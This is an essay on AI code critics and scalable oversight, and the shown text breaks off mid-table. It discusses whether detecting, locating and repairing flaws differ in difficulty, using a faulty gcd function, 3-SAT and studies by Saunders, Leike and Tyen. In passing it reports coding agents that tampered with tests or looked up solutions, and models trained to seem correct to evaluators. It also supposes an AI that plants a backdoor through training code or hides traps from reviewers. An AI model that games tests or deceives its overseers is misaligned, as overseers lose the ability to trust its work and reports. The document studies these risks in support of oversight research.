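# Can AI critics find flaws they cannot fix, and is that enough for oversight?

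## What a code critic does, and four claims that are often confused

An AI critic is an AI model that reads a piece of work and describes what is wrong with it. Interest in critics comes from the concern that AI models now produce more work, and harder work, than people can check by hand. If spotting an error is easier than correcting it, a critic could check work that it could neither produce nor repair. Program code is a good place to test this because anyone can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real and whether a proposed fix works.

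### Reviewing a change to a program

Programmers who share a program seldom edit the main copy directly. They work on a separate version, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which according to GitHub's *About pull requests* "proposes merging code changes from one branch into another". A reviewer, either a person or an AI, examines the change and comments on particular lines. The team then accepts the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. This process is called code review, and its main purpose is to catch bugs before they reach the main copy.

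Most projects also run tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A passing test is evidence about that one input, so a careful reader can still find a fault that every test misses.

AI models now take part in this routine on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that reviews every pull request inside OpenAI and, by October 2025, was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Earlier tools usually showed a model only the changed lines. OpenAI's critic can search the whole codebase and run code, and the team found that this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

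### How human judgement becomes a training signal

Critics also matter during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. Developers now combine this with training on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

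The method is only as reliable as the judgments it learns from. Suppose a person compares two versions of a function, misses a bug in the tidier one, and prefers it. The reward model learns that preference, and the language model learns to write tidy code with that kind of bug. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model may learn to produce answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed.

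Automatic checks have a similar weakness. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that tests, scoring guides and AI judges are all stand-ins for what the user wanted, and that a model under training learns to exploit the difference. The team's coding agents sometimes looked up the published solution or tampered with the tests. The team considers expert human review harder to fool, but says nobody can supply enough of it.

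Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described it as making good use of limited human oversight in training, and in 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The first definition is about scarce time and the second about scarce ability, and code review is short of both. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code must grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

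Researchers have proposed several such methods, including debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mostly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Trębacz nonetheless presents OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. The last two accounts are compatible if "protocol" means an elaborate scheme like debate, because a critic that comments on pull requests is much simpler, though it is in daily use.

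### One faulty function

*QuixBugs* is a collection of 40 short programs, each with a fault on a single line. They come from a contest that the search startup Quixey ran from 2011 to 2013, in which programmers had one minute to supply a fix. One of the programs should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, print the faulty version:

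```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The expression `a % b` means the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`. The function is meant to call itself on smaller and smaller numbers until the second one reaches zero. With 35 and 21, this happens instead:

```
gcd(35, 21)
gcd(14, 21)     because 35 % 21 = 14
gcd(14, 21)     because 14 % 21 = 14
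gcd(14, 21)     and so on without end
```

The second number never changes, so the function can finish only if that number was zero at the start. Python eventually gives up with an error about too many nested calls. The Java version fails in the same way on all five of its tests, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018). The fix changes one line:

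```python
        return gcd(b, a % b)
```

Now gcd(35, 21) leads to gcd(21, 14), then gcd(14, 7), then gcd(7, 0), and the answer is 7. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a review in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku traced the same example and made the same change. The new line is correct beyond this one example because gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a % b) whenever b is not zero, a theorem stated in course notes from the University of Toronto. For positive whole numbers, the remainder is smaller than b, so the second number keeps shrinking until it reaches zero.

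A reviewer can do four different things with this function. Detection is judging correctly that it contains a flaw, without saying where. Location is naming the actual flaw and where it arises. Here, the last line passes `b` along unchanged. A witness is an input or short demonstration that shows the flaw is real, such as the pair 35 and 21. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019) uses the word in this sense for a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 2 that a faulty program classifies as isosceles instead of equilateral. Repair is a change that removes the flaw and leaves correct behaviour intact.

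These steps don't have to come in that order or from the same reviewer. When Sobania and colleagues showed the faulty function to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, it replied that the code appeared correct. They then gave it a witness, the inputs 4 and 5 with the resulting error message, and it explained the endless repetition and wrote a working version. Across all 40 programs, hints of this kind raised the number of correct fixes from 19 to 31. Current models are far stronger, but the example shows how much a witness can help.

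Detecting that an answer is flawed and locating the flaw are also different abilities. Saunders and colleagues trained models to judge whether an answer had flaws and to write critiques of it. On summaries and a logic puzzle, the models were better at telling good answers from bad than their critiques would suggest, so they had some grasp of flaws that they did not put into words. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the judgments. Saunders and colleagues suspect this was partly because their scoring used an answer key to discard invalid critiques.

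Location and repair can also occur separately, which gives four possible outcomes for the faulty function:

| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Located** | The reviewer points to the unchanged second number and corrects the line. | The reviewer points to the unchanged second number but has no working correction. |
| **Not located** | Someone replaces the whole function with a sound one and never learns which line was wrong. | The fault stays in the program and nobody knows where it is. |

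Hopes for AI critics rest on the top right cell, where a critic finds a flaw it cannot fix. The reverse, in the bottom left cell, also occurs. In tests by Sobania and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes produced a complete working rewrite without identifying the original bug, and they did not count those answers as fixes.

A patch can also hide a symptom that nobody has understood. A programmer who sees the error on 4 and 5 might add a line that returns 1 whenever the nested calls run too deep. The crash disappears, and a test on 4 and 5 passes, because their greatest common divisor is 1. But the function now also returns 1 for 35 and 21, whose greatest common divisor is 7, and it no longer raises an error. Programmers call a change that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. Someone who looks only at the test results cannot tell this patch from a correct one.

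### Recall and precision

A reviewer's recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Its precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If a set of changes contains 10 real flaws and a critic makes 8 reports, 6 of them correct, its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/8, or 75%. The other 2 reports are false alarms, a term that also covers the rejection of correct work. If the critic instead made 30 reports and caught 9 of the 10 flaws, its recall would rise to 90%, but its precision would fall to 30%, and someone would have to read 21 false alarms.

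Which critic is better depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues want their critic to report a finding only when it is worth a programmer's attention, and their measure of that worth comes to

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where p is the chance that the finding is right, S is what a real catch saves, V is the cost of checking the finding, and F is the harm done by a false alarm. Take some invented figures: a real catch saves 60 minutes, checking any report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes 5 more. A report with a 75% chance of being right is then worth about 34 minutes. At 30% it is worth 4.5 minutes, and at 20% it costs more than it saves. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its deployed critic for this reason, since programmers stop using a tool that interrupts them for nothing. During training the company prefers the opposite balance, because there an oversensitive check does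 little harm.

Precision also depends on how much of the work is flawed. Consider a critic that rejects 90% of flawed changes and 5% of correct ones. If 10 changes in 100 are flawed, about two thirds of its rejections are right. If only 2 in 100 are flawed, about a quarter of its rejections are right.

### Four claims under one slogan

People who put their hopes in critics often say that evaluation is easier than generation, or that verification is easier than generation. The slogan can mean at least four things:

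1. Judging a finished solution is easier than producing it.
2. Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it.
3. Finding a flaw is easier than fixing it.
4. Certifying that no flaw remains is easier than writing flawless work.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that judging a finished solution is generally easier than producing one. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play. A paper for a leading AI conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. Two committees can still agree and miss the same error. Leike also gives exceptions, such as programs that might contain a deliberate trap. Nobody can safely run such a program to see what it does, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the trap.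 The Qwen Team argues that for today's coding agents, producing an elaborate solution has become easy and checking it reliably is now the harder job. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as checking. Spectators can read the score from a scoreboard, but a user's wishes are often incomplete until a bad result shows what is missing.

Saunders and colleagues make the claim about confirmation when they write that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." The gcd function supports this, since someone who has never seen the code can run it on 35 and 21 and watch it fail. But much of the ease comes from having a witness, in this case the input that triggers the bug. A critic that writes only "this may fail under heavy load" leaves most of the search to the reader.

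Trębacz and colleagues offer something close to an argument for the claim that finding flaws is easier than fixing them. They observe that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed checks. But this compares finding a flaw with writing the whole change, and a repair starts from code that is already mostly right. A flaw in a program's overall design may take a sentence to describe and months to fix, but in the gcd function the repair is trivial once the reviewer understands the fault. So the claim that finding is easier than fixing can be false even where judging a solution is much easier than producing it.

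Certification is a different kind of task. Suppose a program returns f(x) on input x and should return s(x). A single input where f(x) ≠ s(x) shows that the program is flawed. It is flawless only if f(x) = s(x) for every x, which no list of successful runs can establish when there are infinitely many possible inputs. A short theorem covers every input for the repaired gcd function, but Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation that both Leike and the Qwen Team cite, rules out a general procedure that always decides such questions about what programs do.

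Whether AI critics can find flaws they cannot fix is a question about claim 3 alone, but a person who uses such a critic to supervise AI needs more than that. Unless reported flaws are easy to confirm, the supervisor must either trust the critic or repeat its search. When the critic reports nothing, the supervisor is tempted to assume the code has no flaws. Suppose 10 changes in 100 are flawed, and a critic catches 6 of them with no false alarms. The other 94 changes get a clean review, and 4 of those are flawed. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk, even with a critic that their own company uses on every change.

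## The case that finding flaws is easier than fixing them

People who expect critics to find flaws they cannot fix usually start from the broader principle that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike defends this principle at length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He concludes that if judging is easier, a person judging work with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI producing it.

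### Why judging should be easier than doing

Leike's first example comes from theoretical computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that for many problems checking a solution is easier than finding one. Other examples come from everyday life. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Employers cannot spend as long assessing employees as the employees spend working, but these brief assessments must be somewhat informative. Otherwise, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that stopped assessing people would outcompete the rest.

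The example closest to code review is peer review at the AI conference NeurIPS. Its committees agreed on 77% of decisions after about 12 hours of reviewing per paper, while each paper took more than 1,000 hours to write. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers. Leike points out that the people who compared model answers for OpenAI agreed only about 70% to 80% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the conference, because its committees would agree more often by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones, while two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

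Leike also lists cases where the principle fails. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether encrypted data contains one. In both cases the producer has information that the judge lacks. Sellers of nutritional supplements have a similar advantage, since most buyers can't test the products in a laboratory, and low-quality products often flood the market.

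An AI that wanted to mislead its supervisor could also have this advantage. Leike imagines a malicious AI that writes training code and secretly controls the random numbers the code uses, which is enough to plant a backdoor in the trained model. A reviewer who doesn't know the trick would miss it. The problem is worse when the code may be too dangerous to run, because the reviewer then can't use the most convenient evidence, which is what the code does when it runs.

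Part of Leike's answer is to make the producer supply evidence. Suppose a model writes code that depends on a large number being prime, but gives no reason to think that it is. The critic can point out that the evidence is missing without finding a divisor, and the supervisor can reject the code. The drawback is that supervisors will also reject some code that works.

Most of these examples involve an overall verdict. The smartphone buyer doesn't have to say which component is badly designed, let alone redesign it. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, applied the principle to a case closer to code review. A model might write a codebase that its supervisor could not have written. If a second model names an input and the line of code that fails on it, the supervisor can check that one report. This supports the claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, but the claim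 that finding a flaw is easier than fixing it needs a separate argument.

### One failing input against every input

The best argument is that a critic has less to establish than a repairer. To show that a program is flawed, the critic needs only one input on which it gives the wrong result. The repairer has to produce a changed program that is right on every input, including those nobody has tried, which is much the same burden as certifying that no flaw remains.

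A critic reviewing a program that sells theatre tickets might notice that it sells the last seat twice if two customers both check the seat before either pays. Anyone can confirm the flaw by replaying those two checks and two payments. A fix has to prevent double sales for every possible ordering of requests, including when customers abandon a purchase halfway, without making everyone wait for one slow buyer. A critic could easily find the flaw and have no good fix for it.

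Saunders and colleagues relate this pattern to the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes in complexity theory. Deciding whether a program fails on some input is a problem in NP, on the first rung, if inputs have a limited length and a computer can quickly check the program's result on any one of them. They describe the standard problem on the second rung as asking whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique. A correct repair is such an answer. Theorists expect problems on the second rung to be harder in general, though nobody has proved it.

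This shows that finding a flaw can be easier than fixing it, but gives little evidence of how often it is. The hierarchy describes worst cases, and many real bugs are like the one in the gcd function, where the fix is obvious to anyone who understands the fault. Finding a flaw can also be hard. If a program fails on only one input out of 2<sup>64</sup>, that input is a valid witness, but random testing would almost never hit it.

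Even when a critic finds a witness, it may be hard to check. Leike accepted, in reply to a listener during the 2023 talk, that proving a bug in a large codebase might take a complicated test case, which could also contain mistakes. The supervisor would then need another assistant to look for bugs in the test. Leike describes a series of levels, in which people use assistants they can already check to help them check more capable ones. He says that knowing when to trust the assistant is a central unsolved problem.

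### A puzzle in which errors are easy to point out

The clearest case of an error that is easier to name than to fix is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of some switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and the rule holds if at least one of the three is in the named position. The task is to set the switches so that every rule holds. Here is a small example with four switches:

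```
Rule 1:   A off   or   B off   or   C off
Rule 2:   A on    or   B off   or   D off
Rule 3:   B on    or   C off   or   D off
Rule 4:   C on    or   A off   or   D off
Rule 5:   A on    or   B on    or   C on
```

Suppose someone proposes turning all four switches on. A critic can see by reading down the list that only rule 1 fails. Repairing the proposal is harder. Turning A off satisfies rule 1 but breaks rule 2. Turning B off instead breaks rule 3, and turning C off instead breaks rule 4. Every solution has D off, but rule 1 doesn't mention D. One solution is to turn A and D off and leave B and C on. The critic's report was correct and easy to confirm, but it didn't show how to fix the proposal.

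Pointing out a broken rule does narrow the search, because any solution must change at least one of that rule's three switches. A solver can try changing each of the three, find a broken rule in each result, and branch again. If the nearest solution is k switches away, this method reaches it after exploring at most 3<sup>k</sup> sequences of k changes. That is 9 sequences for k = 2 and about 3.5 billion for k = 20. Pointing out an error therefore makes the repair quick when little is wrong, but helps much less when many parts have to change together.

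The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was a stronger claim about how hard 3-SAT is. With n switches there are 2<sup>n</sup> settings, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n.

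Checking a proposed setting still takes only one pass through the rules, and nobody knows whether 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question. OpenAI's algorithm makes even less difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it still amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

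The refutation is also a good example of checking without understanding. OpenAI verified the result with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Impagliazzo, who helped prepare a clearer account for publication, called the first version completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

### The first large trial of written critiques

The 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues was the first major attempt to test whether AI critics help people in practice. Each task asked for a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one case, a model wrote that a story about a quiet king took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft. The team collected more than 6,000 of these questions and summaries, along with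 critiques and revisions by paid workers, and trained language models to imitate them.

In the main trial, workers looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. For each kind of summary, one worker had no help and another saw eight critiques from the model, which made six conditions. Workers with help could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

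They found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, workers without help found something to criticise 54% of the time, and workers with help 78%. More flaws could simply mean that people were accepting bad suggestions, so the team asked the authors of the misleading summaries to check the results against the flaws they had planted:

| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
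|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Workers' critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Help from the model raised workers' recall on planted flaws by two thirds and left their precision almost unchanged. But the 71% precision is for what workers submitted after choosing among the model's suggestions, so the critic's own precision could have been lower. Even with help, workers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws found across the trial were minor, though workers also found more serious ones.

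The trial does not show that a critic can find flaws people could not. A person needs at most about ten minutes to judge one of these summaries. The model had learned from critiques by the same pool of workers, and Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to write a critique that no worker in that pool would have written. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls the 50% gain surprisingly strong for a model with no superhuman ability, but says the workers may not have been very careful.

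### Whether the models could fix what they criticised

Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries, either with or without seeing a critique they had written. The model then kept whichever it judged better, the original or the revision, and people compared the result with the original.

Large models improved their summaries in both versions. Small models gained little or nothing, and they did very badly when they had to keep every revision. The critiques made a difference only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, they may not have been worth the extra computing, since writing eight new summaries and picking the best took roughly the same amount and worked about as well.

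*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that large models can use their own critiques to improve their work, while small models cannot. This doesn't establish that small models find flaws they cannot fix, because the results are averages over many summaries. A direct test would take only the cases in which a small model named a real flaw and count how many it then failed to fix. The study doesn't report that count. Small models also wrote less helpful critiques, so many of their failed revisions may have followed a bad critique. They may also have discarded good revisions, since the same weak model chose which version to keep.

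Summaries are also hard to use for this purpose because a critique of a summary often contains its own correction. Anyone who can write that the answer should mention a video game can add those words, and one of the model's critiques read, "'principals' should be 'principles'." The team also tested the models on adding six-digit numbers, where a critique had to give both the position of the wrong digit and the correct digit. With critiques like these, finding a flaw is nearly the same as fixing it. In the large models the two abilities improved together, so the study is at best weak evidence that finding flaws is easier than fixing them.

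### Knowing that an answer is bad without saying why

The study's most influential idea is a way of comparing three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and writing a critique. Discriminating corresponds to detection, and critiquing to location. Saunders and colleagues put all three on one scale by measuring how good an answer each ability leads to. The model writes two answers to the same question, and then:

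- the generation score is the average quality of an answer with no selection at all;
- the discrimination score is the quality of whichever answer the model considers less likely to contain a flaw;
- the critique score is the quality of whichever answer survives criticism better, after the model has written a critique of each and a person has judged how valid and severe it is.

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time. A perfect judge choosing between two of its answers would score 75%, because at least one is right that often. Suppose also that the model's own judgment picks a correct answer 65% of the time, and its critiques lead to one 60% of the time. Discrimination then beats generation by 15 points and critique beats it by 10. The 5-point difference is the discriminator-critique gap, which measures how much of the model's ability to judge its answers is missing from its critiques.

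Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Their results support this, since models did better at both discrimination and critique than at generation on every task they could do at all. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) predicts that self-critique will stay hard, because a model that was aware of a flaw would not have produced it. However, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, describe language models that still give an answer and then reject it when asked to check it.

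The more troubling result was that, on summaries, the gap between critique and discrimination stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30% of the best models'. Critiques improved more than enough to keep up with this, but discrimination improved too. There was also a gap on 3-SAT, where a few lines of ordinary code could find a broken rule every time, so a particular AI critic may do badly at a task that is trivial in theory.

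The gap means a supervisor may get no warning, because a critic may have some internal indication that a piece of code is bad and still write nothing useful about it. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike says that a large gap would be very worrying and explains why a small one would be reassuring. If a model hides a trap in some code, a second copy of the same model reviewing that code should be able to recognise the trap and, if the gap is small, would presumably report it.

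The measured gap can be too large or too small. A model might detect the writing style of a worker whose summaries usually contain mistakes, and classify a summary as flawed on that basis. It would then discriminate well without having identified any flaw, and the gap would overstate how much it left unreported. The critique score benefits from a person who discards invalid critiques, which narrows the gap. Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, raised a deeper problem. If people train the models on things that merely seem like flaws to them, the discriminator and the critic could both learn the same mistake, and the gap might be small while real flaws went unreported. Leike agreed that the concern was valid, and proposed training a deliberately deceptive model to test whether the oversight method would catch it.

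### What later work has done with the idea

Leike and colleagues also built a dataset to look for the gap in code, but according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, they struggled to find any clean example of a model that recognised a problem and failed to report it. Leike took this as mildly good news about the models of 2022, but still worried that the gap on summaries did not shrink as models got larger. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another use of the gap, in a test of how well models understand human values. The test compares knowing what a value is with knowing why it applies.

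Researchers who train critics, including the team behind OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, have had to decide what a good critique should achieve. One option is to reward critiques that lead to better revisions. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a simple simulation of what happens when a model revises its answer again and again. Let r be the chance that a round of criticism turns a wrong answer into a right one, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. In the long run, the share of right answers settles where the two effects balance, at

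$$\frac{r}{r+b}$$

That is 75% with the simulation's settings for a strong critic (r = 0.3, b = 0.1) and 33% with those for a weak critic (r = 0.15, b = 0.3). A critic that often objects to correct work can therefore leave the work's author worse off than before, which is a reason to train discrimination as well. *Critique-RL* (2025) does this with a separate reward for judging answers correctly. On grade-school mathematics problems, its critics were 5 to 6 points better at discrimination than critics trained by the earlier method.

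*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked models to check their answers and then correct them, while recording activity inside the network. One internal signal predicted which errors a model would manage to correct, although nothing in its outward behaviour did. This is good evidence that models can detect errors they lack the knowledge to fix. It is less direct evidence that they can locate those errors, since a model can detect that an answer is wrong without being able to identify the mistake.

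Other results point the opposite way. *CriticEval* (2024) scored models on correcting answers, giving feedback on them and comparing them, and correction was the easiest of the three. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models and found that the ability to detect errors could be almost unrelated to the ability to correct them. A Claude model detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected their errors more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. Repairs in the switch puzzle also get rapidly harder as more switches have to change.

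*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the gap between producing facts and verifying them tends to widen as the models get smaller. The smaller Gemini models and GPT models of every size were also biased towards confirming whatever statement they were checking, which would make them more likely to miss flaws as critics.

Leike, now at Anthropic, is more optimistic about alignment in general than in 2022, but less so about this part of it. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike writes that the team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. Their best guess is that extra reasoning doesn't help on the tasks for which they had reliable labels, so an AI assistant had little to add.

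## The case that finding the flaw is the harder half

People who doubt that AI critics will be enough for oversight often start by questioning the claim that verification is easier than generation. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives this claim as its author's best guess at where they disagree with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects checking solutions to be generally easy. The doubt matters because a critic that noticed few flaws would be a poor supervisor even if it could fix every one it noticed.

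### A program that halts

In December 2022, alignment researchers debated a simple counterexample to the slogan, in which producing a solution is easy but judging one is impossible in general. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

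One reply is that an overseer can refuse work they cannot check. Suppose they ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches all possible proofs for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if the axioms contradict each other. The overseer can ask for a program that obviously halts, such as one with no loops or recursion, without settling whether they do. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for more sand instead of measuring the pile more precisely.

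The overseer can also ask for evidence, as Leike suggests. Someone who sees only the product of two large primes may have to factor it to learn that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check this quickly if the producer also supplies the primes.

Refusing doubtful work is less useful against a producer who wants bad work accepted, because that producer would submit a program that seems obviously fine but contains a hidden trick. Defenders of the slogan answer that another AI could point out the trick, and the overseer would then recognise it. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. Sceptics reply that fixing every reported hole doesn't show that none are left. There are no known examples of holes that people cannot confirm, but sceptics give this little weight because people shown such a hole would probably fail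 to recognise it.

The two sides of this debate are often arguing about different claims, and none of their arguments settles whether finding a flaw is easier than fixing it. The halting example shows that judging a finished solution is not always easier than producing one, though an overseer who can refuse work has an easier job than one who must judge everything. The defenders' point about security holes concerns confirming a reported flaw, while the sceptics' worry concerns certifying that no holes remain.

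### Searching a whole program for one mistake

Finding a flaw in a program is arguably harder than fixing it because the search is larger. Someone looking for a flaw knows neither where it is nor what kind it is. It could be a wrong comparison on one line, or two distant functions that make different assumptions about the same value. Once they find it, they can usually ignore most of the program and change a few lines.

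Invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose one line in a 5,000-line program is wrong, and a programmer would consider 50 possible replacements for any given line. They have 250,000 possible repairs to consider if they don't know which line is wrong, and 50 if they do. If two lines are wrong together, there are about 12.5 million pairs of lines to consider, but only 2,500 pairs of replacements for the right pair. Real reviewers don't search blindly, but they still have to read a lot of code that turns out to be fine. Even Leike's argument for AI critics starts from the observation that people are bad at finding all the bugs in code.

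Coding agents, AI models that can read and edit files and run commands, also spend much of their effort searching. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports that agents built on five language models spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, locating the fault before writing their first patch. Among failed repairs, *BLAgent* (2026) attributes 26.6% to choosing the wrong lines within the right function, and 18.1% to writing a bad patch after locating the fault correctly. These agents started with bug reports describing the problem, but a critic reviewing a new change usually has no such description and doesn't know whether there is a problem at all.

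The argument is weaker when a repair requires edits in several places. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested agents on bugs of this kind. Some were very hard to fix even when the edits were close together, because the edits differed so much from one another. The agents located 40% to 75% of the bugs and repaired 27% to 93%, so the agent with the highest repair rate must have fixed some bugs that it had not located by the study's standard.

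A wide-ranging repair also requires a search. *LoLBench* (2026) gave 28 agents proposals for changes to large software systems and examined their failures. For 19 agents, the most common problem was locating the code to change, usually because they found only some of the relevant modules. For the other nine, it was editing the code. So a critic can find one symptom of a design flaw while the repairer still has to find everything the flaw affects.

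### Work produced to pass review

Finding flaws may get harder when training rewards an AI for satisfying its reviewer. Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building an AI that can help with alignment research, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. A commenter objected that choosing research plans because they look promising to a reviewer also favours plans that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

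Another commenter illustrated the objection with numbers. Suppose 2<sup>200</sup> possible documents look like promising proposals to a reviewer, and only 2<sup>100</sup> of them are correct. If an AI picks one of the promising documents at random, the chance that it is correct is

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100}$$

Better reviewing improves these odds, but selecting more strongly for documents that look promising doesn't. The commenter guessed that 2<sup>300</sup> documents might pass the quick checks used in training, 2<sup>200</sup> might survive a month of study by an expert, and 2<sup>150</sup> might survive five years. Even then, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor is correct would be 2<sup>-50</sup>, about one in a quadrillion.

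The main reply was that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to human authors and would imply that almost all convincing human research is wrong. People try to work out what is true and write that down, rather than choosing at random among convincing documents. The other side answered that human authors can examine their own reasoning and that their mistakes are mostly honest, whereas an AI that learned only from reviewers' approval might have found a way to earn it without working out what is true.

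The participants also disagreed about how quickly good work becomes easier than deception. One thought that fooling the reviewer is easier when the evaluation is short, but that doing good work rapidly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics can point out holes. They used cryptography as a test case, since recognising a good cipher seems easier than inventing one. But a sceptic estimated that designing the cipher AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning which attacks a cipher must resist, and even then nobody had proved AES secure. If the estimate is right, counting only the effort of a single review leaves out most of the effort of learning how to review.

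Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones that look good. He hoped that people with AI assistance would remain better at judging proposals than at producing them. They could also reject some good proposals without much loss, because an AI can always write more.

In code, training against a reviewer can make the remaining flaws harder to find, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose a model's code contains 90 obvious flaws, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 10 obscure ones, of which it catches 10%. The reviewer's recall, the share of all flaws it catches, is 82%. Now suppose training on the reviewer's verdicts removes nine tenths of the obvious flaws and none of the obscure ones. The total falls from 100 flaws to 19, and the number the reviewer misses falls from 18 to about 10, but its recall drops to 48%. This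 kind of training removes the flaws that are easy to find, whether or not they are easy to fix, so finding the remaining flaws tends to become harder than fixing them.

### Models that missed mistakes they could correct

The best-known experiment on this question is in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), which separated finding a mistake from correcting it. The team collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the puzzles, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, on matching brackets, the team used a program to find the mistake. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorted four words correctly for three steps and then left out "hypochlorite".

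The team then asked five models to name the first mistaken step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.87% of the time when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2 reached at most 25%.

To test correction separately, they told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. It discarded that step, generated up to eight replacements until one was different, and continued from there. As a comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right:

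| Puzzle | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% |
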